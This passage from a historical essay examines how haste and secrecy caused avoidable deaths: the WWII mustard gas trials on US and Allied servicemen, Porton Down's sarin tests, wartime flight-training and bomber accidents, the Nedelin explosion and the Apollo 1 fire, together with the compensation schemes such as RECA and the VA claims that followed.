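Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA). Claimants had to show that they had lived in a listed area at the right time and developed a listed disease, but not that fallout caused it. Downwinders in parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona could receive $50,000, and the Act also covered uranium miners and people who took part in the tests. Under the old rules the government approved 27,311 downwinder claims and denied 5,311, according to the Justice Department's *AWARDS TO DATE 04/20/2026* (2026).

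The Act expired in 2024. Congress renewed it in July 2025, raised the downwinder payment to $100,000 and extended eligibility to all of New Mexico, Idaho and Utah. The renewed law also covers illness linked to Manhattan Project waste in certain areas. For New Mexico claims, people must have lived in the state for a total of one year between 1944 and 1962 and must file by 31 December 2027 (New Mexico Political Report, *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation*, 2026). By 17 November 2026, people had filed over 67,000 claims, and the government had approved over 14,000 of them, worth more than $1 billion (Justice Department, 2026). Nearly 50,000 claims were pending in October (WBAP, *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M*, 2026).

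These payments do not measure how many people fallout harmed. Even if Trinity caused several times as many cancers as the National Cancer Institute estimated, most of the cancers that now qualify for payment in New Mexico would have occurred anyway. No medical test can identify the ones fallout caused, so almost nobody would be paid if the law required individual proof. Congress chose to pay many people whom fallout did not harm so that the people it did harm would not be turned away.

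The list of diseases still excludes some claimants. Tina Cordova, the New Mexico campaigner, has two friends with prostate and bone cancer who do not qualify. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) reported that in July 2026 she joined members of Congress who were planning a bill to add diseases and places, raise the payment to $150,000 and extend the deadline by 15 years. RECA does not cover the Marshallese. A 1986 settlement gave them a $150 million fund, and a tribunal later awarded them more than $2 billion, most of which the United States has never paid.

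## Why did armies expose their own soldiers to poison gas?

In the First World War, armies gassed some of their own soldiers by accident, because they used chlorine before they could control where it went. In the Second World War, the United States and its allies deliberately exposed tens of thousands of their own servicemen to mustard gas and similar agents, largely to test ointments and find out how long protective clothing would keep them safe. The researchers got useful answers, but they could have got them with much less harm to the men.

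### Chlorine and mustard gas in the First World War

Early in 1915 Germany was short of artillery shells, so the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from industrial cylinders and letting the wind carry it. German troops dug more than 5,000 cylinders into their trenches near Ypres, in Belgium, and waited weeks for the right wind. Meanwhile, Allied shells hit a few cylinders, and the gas killed some of the Germans nearby. On 22 April the Germans opened the rest, and the defenders fled from about four miles of the front. But the German commanders regarded the attack as an experiment and had not brought up enough reserves to exploit it. Their infantry had only crude gas pads and did not want to follow the cloud too closely. With a little more preparation, the army might have had both reserves and masks.

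The Allied soldiers had no masks, so they held wet cloths over their faces, some soaked in urine. Within a week the British War Office had asked the public for cotton pads, and volunteers quickly made tens of thousands. But cotton wool let chlorine through when dry and was almost impossible to breathe through when wet, which an hour's test would have revealed. Better masks followed within weeks, partly because the physiologist John Scott Haldane and his colleagues breathed chlorine themselves to test them.

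That September the British released their own chlorine at Loos, in northern France. The wind was weak, and in places it blew the wrong way. Some of the officers in charge of the cylinders objected, but their superiors ordered them to keep to the timetable. The gas injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, although only seven died.

Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and Britain hurried to copy it. Despite its name, mustard gas is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly. Its burns appear only hours after contact, so factory workers could finish a shift without knowing they were injured. At the works near Bristol that made the gas and filled shells with it, about 1,100 workers suffered some 1,400 illnesses in six months, and several died. The British shells reached the front only two months before the war ended.

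American factories had similar problems in the next war. According to *Veterans at Risk* (1993), the Institute of Medicine's review of the American gas programme, the Army's Chemical Warfare Service had the worst safety record in the War Department in 1942 and 1943. At Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, doctors recorded over 1,000 cases of mustard poisoning in two years, most from slow leaks of vapour. By the end of the war the Service had one of the best records. But production had passed its peak by then, so the improvement does not prove that the factories could have been as safe at full speed.

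### How the American trials worked

In June 1942 the War Department approved a request to use volunteers in tests of mustard gas and lewisite, an arsenic compound that also blisters the skin. By the end of the war, more than 60,000 servicemen had taken part. Most had only patch tests, in which researchers put a drop of liquid on the forearm, often to try out an ointment. Instructors also used such drops in basic training to make recruits take gas seriously. A few of these men later said they remembered the test only because of a faint scar.

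At least 4,000 men had much heavier exposures, in contaminated fields or in gas chambers. For some field tests, aircraft dropped 125 to 550 tons of mustard gas on a stretch of land. Men crossed it one hour to three days later, occasionally throwing themselves to the ground as soldiers on patrol would. In other field tests, the men wore no protective clothing and only some had masks. The number of heavily exposed men may well be higher than 4,000, because only the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington kept accurate records of its nearly 2,500 subjects.

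The Navy's chamber was a 10-by-15-foot room that held ten men. The staff usually kept it at 90°F and 65% humidity to imitate the tropics, where mustard gas does more damage. The men put on gas masks and suits treated with chemicals that slowed the vapour, and stayed inside for an hour, sometimes up to four. They then kept the suits on for at least another four hours. The next day, medical staff examined their skin. Men without serious burns went back into the chamber daily or every other day. A man's test normally ended only when some part of his body turned intensely red, which the laboratory called a "man break".

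Researchers measured exposure by multiplying the concentration of the gas by the time:

exposure (mg·min/m³) = concentration (mg/m³) × minutes

An hour of exposure at 20 mg/m³, the estimated average concentration on First World War battlefields, gives a dose of 1,200 mg·min/m³. That is enough to burn bare skin badly in hot weather, and it can kill a person without a mask.

Carhart (1945), in *Chamber Tests with Human Subjects*, a report from the Navy laboratory, counted how many one-hour exposures men in treated suits could take before they "broke". These are some of the results:

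| Concentration (mg/m³) | Men | Average number of one-hour exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 114 | At least 4.5 |
| 50 | 8 | At least 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 |

On bare skin, ten times the concentration does the same damage in about a tenth of the time. But the suits lasted almost as long at 100 mg/m³ as at 10, and protected men for four to eight hours in total. This was useful to commanders because it meant that, for men in these suits, they needed to track exposure time more than the concentration of the gas.

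### How the Navy recruited men and kept them in the chamber

Many of the men had volunteered to "test summer clothing" in exchange for extra leave, and learned about the gas only when they arrived. A 1943 Navy report supports their accounts, describing offers of leave and a change of scenery and advising against telling the men too much at first.

Charlie Cavell was 19 when he volunteered for the gas experiments in return for two weeks' leave. In an NPR investigation published by WFDD, he recalled that the chamber door had no handle on the inside. He came out with blisters as big as half-dollar coins. An officer told him and the others that they would go to military prison if they ever talked about the experiments.

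Some men who fell ill during the tests said officers threatened them with court martial if they didn't go back into the chamber. The Navy's report recommended giving reluctant men a short talk and, if necessary, a mild telling-off. It advised handling "malingerers and psychoneurotics" by "minimizing their symptoms and sending them into the chamber", though a medical officer had to approve each entry. One man's record notes mild laryngitis, a known sign of inhaling mustard gas, after his third session. The staff sent him in twice more, and his laryngitis became severe.

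At Camp Sibert in Alabama, the Army had to stop its tests because it ran out of willing subjects. The official explanation was that commanders discouraged their men from volunteering because they did not want to replace them. An Army historian who was there suspected that the men had seen the scars on those who came back from the tests. If he was right, many of the Navy's volunteers might also have refused had they known what to expect.

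### Testing by race

Some researchers grouped their subjects by race. Susan Smith, a historian at the University of Alberta, found at least nine such projects and described them in *Mustard Gas and American Race-Based Human Experimentation in World War II* (2008). The projects tested Black, Japanese American and Puerto Rican soldiers, with white soldiers as the standard for comparison. Rollins Edwards, a Black soldier, told NPR that officers had ordered him into a chamber to see what the gas would do to "black skins" (MPR News, *Secret World War II chemical experiments tested troops by race*, 2015).

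Smith suggests that the Army may have been looking for an "ideal chemical soldier" who could fight in contaminated areas while white troops stayed back. Louis Bessho, a Japanese American subject, told his son that researchers wanted to know whether gas would affect the Japanese as it affected white people. According to a Rafu Shimpo report on Smith's work, the researchers found no racial differences.

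### What doctors already knew

The researchers had good reason to expect lasting harm. In 1928 Colonel Harry Gilchrist, who soon became head of the Chemical Warfare Service, published a study of gassed veterans that linked mustard gas to emphysema, asthma and chronic bronchitis. In 1933 he and a colleague added chronic eye disease. But the Army's 1941 manual on treating gas casualties left these findings out. In 1943 government scientists circulated a review that cited only an older book, which dismissed most of the veterans' complaints as psychosomatic.

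Nobody followed the subjects' health after the war, which is the main reason the number who became ill is unknown. The Institute of Medicine therefore had to rely mainly on evidence from factory workers in Japan and Britain, soldiers gassed in battle, and cancer patients treated with related drugs. It concluded that mustard gas causes cancers of the skin and respiratory tract, chronic lung disease and recurrent eye disease, and that taking part in the trials could cause lasting psychological harm.

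### Did the trials have to do so much harm?

The military case for testing on people was reasonable. Both sides had large stocks of gas, and the Institute of Medicine accepted that the researchers expected many casualties and thought they were saving lives. Whether or not a gas attack was likely, the Army had to test its suits before one happened. Animals were a poor substitute for soldiers because they don't wear uniforms or sweat in the same way.

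Tests on cloth could have replaced some of the human trials. Carhart's laboratory had blown mustard vapour over small discs of treated fabric and found that the amount leaking through barely depended on the concentration. He wrote that the human trials confirmed this. Some confirmation was worthwhile, because cloth in a machine does not bend or get soaked with sweat, but confirming the result did not require burning men at nine concentrations.

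The laboratory could also have stopped each man's test earlier. In some of the four-hour trials, Carhart exposed the men only once. He assumed that those with moderate redness would have "broken" at the next exposure, and he relied on this assumption in his results. He could have treated moderate redness as the end point for everyone and spared many of the men their worst burns.

In another Navy experiment, most of the men wore ordinary clothing with carbon-treated suspenders, so that researchers could compare the skin under the straps with the skin around them. Only a few men got treated underwear, although giving it to everyone would not have affected the comparison. Of 24 men in one series, 13 suffered severe burns to the scrotum, some of which took a month to heal.

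The masks were another avoidable danger. Even if a mask kept out 99% of the gas, an hour at 100 mg/m³ would have given the wearer an inhaled exposure of 60 mg·min/m³. Five sessions would have given him 300, and about 200 is enough to incapacitate half of those exposed. The men also reused their masks, and after 12 to 15 exposures the rubber had absorbed enough mustard gas to inflame their eyes and throats, which new masks would have prevented.

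Telling the men the truth would have taken a few minutes, and following up their health after the war would not have delayed anything. The secrecy was easier to justify during the fighting, since the results showed how long American suits would protect against gas. After the war, the Army could have released the men from their oaths of secrecy, at least for conversations with their doctors.

Besides studying protection, the field tests gathered data on how mustard gas behaved as a weapon. MPR News reported that the Army's highest chemical warfare officer approved a secret plan to use it against Japan that could have killed five million people.

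Gas research produced one unplanned benefit. Scientists at Yale found that nitrogen mustard, a compound related to mustard gas, shrank tumours in mice, and in December 1942 doctors began giving it to cancer patients as an early form of chemotherapy. The treatment came from work on animals and dying patients, not from the chamber tests on soldiers.

### The mustard ship at Bari

On 2 December 1943, German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari, in southern Italy, and sank the American ship *John Harvey*, which was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs for possible use against German forces. The gas leaked into the water and dissolved in oil from other damaged ships, and sailors swam through the mixture.

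The hospital staff did not know what was on the men's skin, so they wrapped many of them in blankets with their oily clothes still on. Washing the men and changing their clothes would have removed much of the poison. Within a day the survivors had symptoms of mustard poisoning, and so did some of the people treating them. American commanders did not want Germany to learn about the cargo, so they confirmed the cause only when they could no longer hide it. Treatment improved with the help of Stewart Alexander, a military doctor who knew about mustard gas.

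Of more than 600 victims treated from the harbour area, 83 died, or about 14%. Only 2% or 3% of mustard casualties died in the First World War, though some of the men at Bari also had injuries from the bombing. The number of civilian deaths is very uncertain, but one later book puts it at almost 1,000. Officials who knew about the cargo could have told the hospitals to undress and wash everyone from the harbour without revealing it, by blaming a fuel or acid spill.

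### Trials in Britain, Canada and Australia

America's allies ran similar trials on a smaller scale. History News Network's *New book says amount of mustard gas exposure in World War II* (2017) gives Smith's figures of more than 2,500 Canadian subjects, 2,500 Australians and 7,000 Britons. She thinks these figures are probably too low. The Australian trials, in tropical Queensland, showed that mustard gas burned men much more severely in the heat. In 2000 the Canadian government acknowledged its tests in Alberta, and in 2004 it offered each surviving subject 24,000 Canadian dollars.

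British scientists tested mustard gas on Indian soldiers at Rawalpindi, reportedly in part to compare their skin with that of British troops. Smith's claim that the United States was the only Ally to test by race (University of Alberta's *U.S. tested mustard gas on troops*) may therefore be wrong.

British tests continued after the war at Porton Down, the military's chemical research station. By then, scientists were more worried about nerve agents, which can kill within minutes. In April 1953 a volunteer went into a coma after scientists put 300 milligrams of the nerve agent sarin on cloth covering his arm. He recovered, and they lowered the dose to 200 milligrams and carried on. On 6 May they gave that dose to Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman who had volunteered for 15 shillings and some leave. He collapsed within about half an hour and died.

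The scientists could have suspended the tests until they understood why the earlier volunteer had collapsed. Britain was not facing a gas attack that spring, so a delay of weeks or months would have done little harm. The coroner held the inquest into Maddison's death in secret and returned a verdict of misadventure. In 2004 a second inquest found that he had been unlawfully killed.

A month after his death, the US Army adopted a version of the Nuremberg Code, the rules on informed consent that judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The Army did not follow these rules consistently. In one exercise at about that time, it used uninformed soldiers to test ways of cleaning up mustard gas and nerve agents. It avoided the approval process by classing the work as part of the soldiers' normal duties, according to an appendix to the Institute of Medicine's review. The Army suspended research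 on human subjects in 1975.

### Veterans' claims

American veterans struggled to get compensation for injuries they had sworn never to mention. Nat Schnurman, a former Navy test subject, sued in 1979 and lost, because the law protects the military from lawsuits over injuries in service. He and others went public in 1990. The next year the government admitted the experiments, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed seven diseases it would accept as caused by the gas. It also relaxed its rules on proof and promised to find about 4,000 of the most heavily exposed men.

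Over the next two decades or so, the VA wrote to only 610 of the men. Officials said the military's records were too poor to trace the rest, but an NPR researcher found more than 1,200 in two months, using the VA's own list and public records. Cavell had the laboratory's notes, which recorded his name, the length of his exposure and the concentration of the gas. The VA had held copies for decades but granted his claims only after NPR asked about them.

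Between 2005 and 2015 the VA denied 1,028 of 1,213 mustard gas claims, and in 2016 only 40 veterans were receiving benefits, according to a report by Senator Claire McCaskill summarized in The Spokesman-Review's *WWII veterans exposed to toxic gas in secret tests denied benefits*. Some of the denials may have been correct, since many old men have bad lungs or skin cancer for other reasons. But the VA was asking veterans for records that the Army had often failed to keep. In 1991 Congress had dealt with a similar problem by telling the VA to presume that everyone who served in Vietnam had been exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange.

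In August 2017 Congress passed McCaskill's proposal to make the VA reconsider the claims it had denied. She estimated that no more than 400 of the men were still alive.

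## What did hurried aircraft and pilot training cost in the Second World War?

Flying accidents killed far more American servicemen than the gas trials did. Between December 1941 and August 1945 the Army Air Forces, later the US Air Force, had 52,651 aircraft accidents inside the United States. Of these, 6,039 were fatal, killing 14,903 people, or about 11 a day. The figures come from the service's Statistical Digest of December 1945, reissued in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011). The digest counts any accident that killed or seriously injured someone, or that caused damage needing at least ten man-hours of repair.

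The digest counts deaths from all Army flying in the country, including deliveries and transport, although RealClearHistory's *Sobering Stats* (2019) describes them as deaths in aircrew training. Training aircraft had half of the accidents and less than a quarter of the deaths, but crews also trained in bombers and fighters. Accidents overseas killed many more. In November 1945 an Army safety officer said the service's flying accidents had killed more than 26,000 people worldwide, according to the Southland Times' *Aviation Accident Rate* (1945). Accidents also killed about 8,200 of the roughly 55,500 men who died in Britain's RAF Bomber Command, or 15%.

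### How much more dangerous did flying become?

A large total can simply mean a lot of flying, and the Army flew about 96 million hours at home during the war. The rates below allow for that:

| Period | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 hours | Deaths per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 341 | 92 | 78 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 1942 | 10,090 | 71 | 2,384 | 17 | 2.1 |
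| 1943 | 20,390 | 64 | 5,603 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 1944 | 16,128 | 45 | 4,973 | 14 | 2.6 |
| January to August 1945 | 5,702 | 43 | 1,865 | 14 | 2.7 |
| Whole period | 52,651 | 55 | 14,903 | 16 | 2.5 |

The accident rate fell by about 40% between 1942 and 1945, but the death rate fell by only about 16%, because each fatal crash killed more people. The two main heavy bombers, the B-17 and B-24, carried crews of about ten and accounted for 6% of the accidents but 31% of the deaths.

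Many experienced airmen had expected much worse. One of TIME's *Army & Navy* columns reported that the accident rate in the first eight months of 1942 was lower than the average for 1930 to 1940, and that the fatality rate had risen "only by a whisker." The digest supports both claims, but they make the record look better than it was. The accident rate had fallen from 144 per 100,000 hours in 1930 to 51 in 1940, so the high rates of the early years raised the average. In early 1942 the rate was about 74, well above the 1940 level. The "whisker" matches the rise in fatal accidents per hour, but deaths per hour rose by about half.

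The digest also allows a rough estimate of how many deaths the hurry caused. If fatal accidents had stayed at their 1940 rate, the same amount of flying would have led to about 4,700 of them instead of 6,039. At 2.5 deaths per accident, the difference is about 3,300 deaths. This estimate could be too high, because wartime crews would have had to practise more dangerous kinds of flying even if training had been slower. It could also be too low, because flying had been getting safer for years and would probably have continued to.

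The training death rate among Army student pilots also rose, from 13 per 1,000 before the war to 20 per 1,000 during it, according to another of TIME's *Army & Navy* columns. The Office of War Information, which released the figures, thought the Army had done well considering how fast it was expanding. The *New York Times* had made the same excuse in July 1918, when it listed 205 fliers killed in American camps and called the number not extraordinary "in View of Quick Training." Getka (2024), in *Quite Young Limbs that Bled*, puts American pilots' combat deaths in the First World War at about 164 and their accidental deaths at several times as many. She blames the accidental deaths on badly built aircraft, poor training and an indifferent military, and rejects the view that they were unavoidable because the technology was young. Whatever the causes, the Army entered the Second World War knowing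 that hurried flight training could kill pilots.

### How the Army saved time

The Army Air Forces grew from 152,125 people in June 1941 to 2,197,114 in June 1943, according to *Personnel, Training and Crews*, a chapter of the same digest. So at most 7% of the people in it in June 1943 could have served for two years.

Before the expansion, the Army took a year to train a pilot. It cut this to nine months in 1939, to 30 weeks in 1940 and to 27 weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A student still flew about 200 hours before he graduated, but he had less time to absorb what he learned. Private flying schools taught the first stage under contract. For the later stages, the Army kept many new graduates as instructors, so some students learned from men who had just qualified.

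Bad weather was probably not the main problem, although new classes arrived every few weeks, which made it hard to wait for good weather. Deaths per flying hour were only about 9% higher from December to February than from June to August. The Army had put many of its schools in the South and West, partly because the winters there were mild.

Pilots also had little practice in the aircraft they would fly in combat. Tillman (2011), a historian of military aviation, writes that some fighter pilots went into battle in 1942 with less than an hour in their assigned model. The 357th Fighter Group trained on the P-39, which had one of the worst accident rates in the Army, and first saw its P-51 Mustangs in England shortly before its first mission. Many of its pilots had flown the Mustang for less than five hours.

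The Army ordered aircraft in large numbers before anyone had flown them. This could save a year or more, because factories could hire workers and make tools while engineers finished the design, but it meant that test pilots found the faults after production had begun. The builders of the Apollo spacecraft later overlapped development and production in a similar way.

### The B-26

In 1939 the Army wanted a fast medium bomber and chose the Martin company's B-26 from drawings. By the time the first one flew in November 1940, the Army had ordered more than 1,000.

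Martin had given the B-26 a small wing to reduce drag. The slowest speed at which an aircraft can stay in the air depends on its weight and the area of its wing:

minimum speed ∝ √(weight ÷ wing area)

The B-26 was heavy and had a small wing, so it had to land fast. Pilots approached the runway at about 150 miles an hour, much faster than they had in training. If an engine failed just after take-off, the pilot had only seconds to stop the aircraft rolling over. The electrically controlled propellers could run out of control when the batteries were low. Many of the mechanics were as new to the aircraft as the pilots.

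The Army wrecked 88 B-26s in the United States in 1942, though crews at MacDill Field in Florida joked, with some exaggeration, about losing "one a day in Tampa Bay." The B-26 had 162 accidents per 100,000 hours that year, compared with 104 for the B-25, a medium bomber with a larger wing. The Army considered ending production but decided to improve the training instead. General James Doolittle and other expert pilots showed crews that they could fly the B-26 safely on one engine. From early 1943, Martin also built the B-26 with a longer wing and a taller tail.

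The accident rate then fell steeply, as it did for most models:

| Aircraft | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary trainers | 45 | 54 | 43 | 39 |
| Advanced trainers | 78 | 64 | 43 | 44 |
| P-40 fighter | 507 | 297 | 127 | 115 |
| P-47 fighter | 245 | 163 | 122 | 97 |
| B-17 heavy bomber | 55 | 39 | 25 | 23 |
| B-24 heavy bomber | 75 | 39 | 33 | 29 |
| B-25 medium bomber | 104 | 44 | 24 | 24 |
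| B-26 medium bomber | 162 | 65 | 37 | 31 |
| B-29 very heavy bomber | – | 72 | 59 | 34 |

*Accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the United States.*

The B-26's accident rate fell by 77% between 1942 and 1944, and so did the B-25's, although only the B-26 got a new wing. The longer wing had about 9% more area, which lowers the minimum speed by only about 4%, and Martin added equipment that offset much of that gain. Better training and maintenance probably account for most of the improvement in both aircraft.

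The B-26 later had one of the lowest combat loss rates of any American bomber in Europe, so it was a reasonable aircraft to build. The Army's mistake was giving it to beginners. A few weeks in an easier twin-engined aircraft would have prepared them much better, and the Army could have kept the B-26 factories running in the meantime.

### The B-29

The B-29 was a much bigger gamble. It was larger and heavier than any bomber the Army had used, and it needed a new engine, the Wright R-3350, which was still in development. The Army had ordered more than 1,600 of the bombers before the first one flew, in September 1942.

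The engine overheated because too little air reached some of its cylinders. Parts of its casing were magnesium, which burns fiercely once it catches fire. The first prototype needed 16 engine changes in its first 27 or so hours of flight. The second prototype had an engine fire on its first flight, in December 1942. On 18 February 1943 it caught fire again over Seattle and crashed into a meat-packing plant. The crash killed Eddie Allen, Boeing's chief test pilot, the ten others on board and about 20 people on the ground.

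The Army investigated the engine but did not stop production. Factories kept building bombers with known faults, and workers at separate modification centres tried to fix the faults. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, had promised to have B-29s bombing Japan from China in the spring of 1944. When he went to Kansas in March to see the first group leave, none of its aircraft was ready. Mechanics from the factories then worked on them for about five weeks, much of the time outdoors in the snow, and got about 150 ready.

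The B-29 crews were not ready either. The first B-29 wing was supposed to have pilots with 400 hours in multi-engined aircraft, but Tillman writes that the Army couldn't find enough. Several bombers crashed on the way to India when their engines overheated. On the first combat mission, against Bangkok on 5 June, 98 bombers took off and five were lost, none to enemy fire.

Ordering the B-29 early gave the Army hundreds of the bombers by March 1945, when it began its most destructive raids on Japan. If the Army had waited for a tested engine, the war might have ended before the bomber was ready. Anyone who thinks it was wrong to burn Japanese cities will see less benefit in having the bombers by then.

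The rush of spring 1944 is harder to defend. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar study, found that the raids from China had been too light and inaccurate to have much effect. The main campaign had to wait for bases in the Mariana Islands, from which B-29s first attacked Japan that November. The Army could have spent the summer fixing the engines and training the crews, and still been ready for the Marianas. But some of the faults might have shown up only under hard use.

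### Was the hurry worth the lives?

Longer training would have had drawbacks, including more fatal accidents. Advanced training aircraft had nearly 8 deaths per 100,000 flying hours, so at that rate another 100 hours each would have killed roughly 8 of every 1,000 pilots. To reduce deaths overall, the extra training would have had to save more pilots than that later.

Germany gave its new pilots about 240 hours of flying early in the war but only about 110 by the last year, because it was short of fuel and had sent instructors to the front. American pilots were getting more than 300 hours by then. The German beginners were easy targets, and as they died, Germany rushed even less experienced pilots forward to replace them. Most of the losses from short training happened in combat, so accident statistics leave them out.

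Another 100 hours of training would also have delayed each pilot by about three months at the wartime pace. This would have been a one-time delay, as with the cooling of fuel at Hanford, if the Army had had the extra airfields, aircraft and instructors. In 1942 it had none to spare. The Allies also needed control of the air before they could invade France in June 1944, and they won it only that spring.

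About 6,600 American servicemen died in an average month of the war, by Tillman's figures. If hurrying caused 3,300 deaths, it passes the break-even test if it shortened the war by more than about two weeks. Counting everyone else who was dying would make the break-even point much shorter. Hurrying in 1942 and 1943 seems likely to have passed this test.

The case for hurrying was much weaker by 1944, when the Army had more trainees than it needed. It cut its intake early that year and lengthened the pilot course again, to 30 weeks. By early 1944 the average fighter pilot had at least 450 hours before he entered combat. Even so, 46% of the deaths at home came after the end of 1943.

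Some late shortcuts still made sense. When the 4th Fighter Group switched to Mustangs in February 1944, its commander, Donald Blakeslee, told his pilots they could learn to fly them "on the way to the target." The Mustang could escort bombers all the way to Berlin, and the bombers needed that protection right away.

The airmen had also accepted more of the risk than the gas-test subjects had. Student pilots had volunteered to fly, knew it was dangerous and could drop out. But they couldn't judge whether a propeller was reliable, and the workers in the Seattle meat plant hadn't agreed to any of the risk.

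### Which losses bought no time?

Many accidents came from faults that the Army could have corrected without delaying anyone. It already had an example of such a fix from 1935, when the prototype of the B-17 crashed at Wright Field in Ohio because the crew had forgotten to release a lock on the tail controls. Test pilots then wrote a checklist of steps to go through before take-off. It took a few minutes to use, and checklists became standard on large aircraft.

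The design of the controls caused another set of accidents. In the B-17, the switches for the wheels and the wing flaps were side by side and looked the same. Pilots who meant to raise the flaps after landing sometimes raised the wheels, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly. The Army had classed these accidents as pilot error. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field, noticed that pilots of some other aircraft, whose controls were less alike, rarely made the mistake. He suggested fixing a small rubber wheel to one control and a flap-shaped wedge to the other so pilots could tell them apart by touch. In one 22-month period, the Army recorded 457 accidents in which pilots had confused the two controls.

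Accident patterns are hard to see from a single airfield. During the war the Army set up a central flying safety office, which collected a standard report on every accident, compared aircraft and causes, and worked with safety officers at the bases. If the death rate had stayed at its 1942 level, about 1,400 more people would have died in the flying done in 1944 and 1945. The safety office deserves some of the credit, but pilots and mechanics were also gaining experience, and the Army was no longer expanding so fast. Accidents in primary trainers, where every student was a beginner, fell only slightly.

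Some of the research came too late for the wartime schools. The Office of the Air Surgeon's *The influence of age and experience on aircraft accident rates* is dated 12 December 1945, more than three months after Japan surrendered. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published a study of 460 errors that pilots had made with their controls. In about half of them, the pilot had mistaken one control for another. The order of the throttle, propeller and fuel-mixture levers still varied between aircraft, so a pilot who changed models could reach for a lever in its old position and move a different one.

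## How did deadlines contribute to the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 deaths?

During the Cold War, Soviet and American rocket engineers often rushed to meet deadlines that mattered more politically than militarily. The deadliest result was the Nedelin disaster of 24 October 1960, when a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad with about 250 people around it. Crews were repairing it while it was full of fuel because their superiors wanted a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

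The missile was the first R-16, a new intercontinental weapon. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the accident from eyewitness accounts and official documents. After crews fuelled the missile on 23 October, a fault in a control panel burst some of the seals that kept propellant out of the engine lines. The missile could then stay fuelled for at most two days. There was no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellant would have made it unusable for another attempt. The general who ran the test range later said his team had proposed draining it anyway but was overruled. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, sat in a chair within 20 metres of the missile, and his subordinates did not enforce the safety rules in front of him.

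To save time, technicians carried out several operations at once. They switched on the missile's batteries while the device that started its systems in sequence was still in the wrong position. When someone reset the device, it triggered the second-stage engine, and the flame burst the fuel tank directly below. Official records list 92 deaths, including Nedelin's, while The Space Review, an online magazine, gives a range of 60 to 150.

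Resetting the device before switching on the batteries would have prevented the explosion, and sending bystanders away would have saved many lives. Neither step would have taken long. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* cites the Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok as saying that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule. The next R-16 did not fly until February 1961, so trying to save days delayed the tests by more than three months.

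### The Apollo 1 fire

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. A memorandum from Vice President Johnson, reprinted in The Black Vault's *Exploring the Unknown*, had advised him that a landing was the first spectacular feat in which the Americans had a chance of overtaking the Soviets. By January 1967 NASA was a month away from launching the first Apollo crew. On 27 January the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into their spacecraft in Florida, on top of an unfuelled rocket, to rehearse the countdown.

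The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly more than the 14.7 psi of the air outside. The extra pressure kept air out and pushed the cabin walls outwards, as would happen in space. In orbit, the cabin would hold oxygen at only 5 psi. Oxygen contributes about 3.1 psi of the pressure of ordinary air, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air, and no nitrogen to absorb heat. Materials that only smoulder in air can burn fiercely in those conditions, and the cabin contained plenty of them, including nylon netting, Velcro, and items that staff had brought in for the test and would have removed before the flight.

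At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire. NASA's review board never found the exact source, but concluded in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* that the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor, on the left side of the cabin. To get out, the men had to remove a hatch that opened inwards, which took at least 90 seconds in normal conditions, and the pressure inside held it shut. If the pressure inside is 2 psi higher than outside, it pushes on a hatch of roughly 1,000 square inches with about a ton of force, and the fire quickly raised the pressure further. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report. The men lost consciousness soon afterwards and died from inhaling toxic gases. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to open the hatches, and the first firemen took almost nine minutes to arrive.

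The planners had not classed the test as hazardous, mainly because they associated danger with fuel and explosives. The launch centre therefore did not apply the usual procedures for a hazardous test, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the site. No fire, rescue or medical teams stood by.

Pure oxygen also had a good record. NASA had used it on all 16 crewed flights of its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, and in many hours of ground tests. But the danger was known. NASA had published a study of cabin fires in 1964, and other laboratories had suffered serious oxygen fires. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, a manager at General Electric, wrote to warn Joseph Shea, who ran the spacecraft programme, not to rely too much on the record of Mercury and Gemini.

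The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) offers one explanation for why so many trained people missed the danger. A fire needs oxygen, fuel and an ignition source, and NASA officials believed they had removed every ignition source. Partly for that reason, the designers had left out a fire extinguisher and a quick-opening hatch. They also worried that an extinguisher might give off toxic fumes and that a quick-opening hatch might open by accident in space. Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 after the hatch of his Mercury capsule blew off early. Still, with so much wiring in the cabin, relying entirely on preventing a spark was unwise.

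### What NASA had told the contractor

North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had been in trouble for some time. In December 1965 Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, sent the company's president highly critical notes, now known as the *Phillips Report* (1965). The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew was more than a year late. Workmanship was poor, and NASA's inspectors found many defects that the company's inspectors had missed. The company was also shipping equipment that still needed thousands of hours of work. Phillips wrote that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance."

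His notes did not mention cabin fires or pure oxygen. He had begun the review because the company kept missing its deadlines, and he demanded both better quality and a return to schedule. He recommended handling the most urgent problems "by a short-cut route" and meeting the normal requirements afterward. In a letter sent the same day, his superior George Mueller said his only purpose was to carry out Apollo on schedule and within planned costs.

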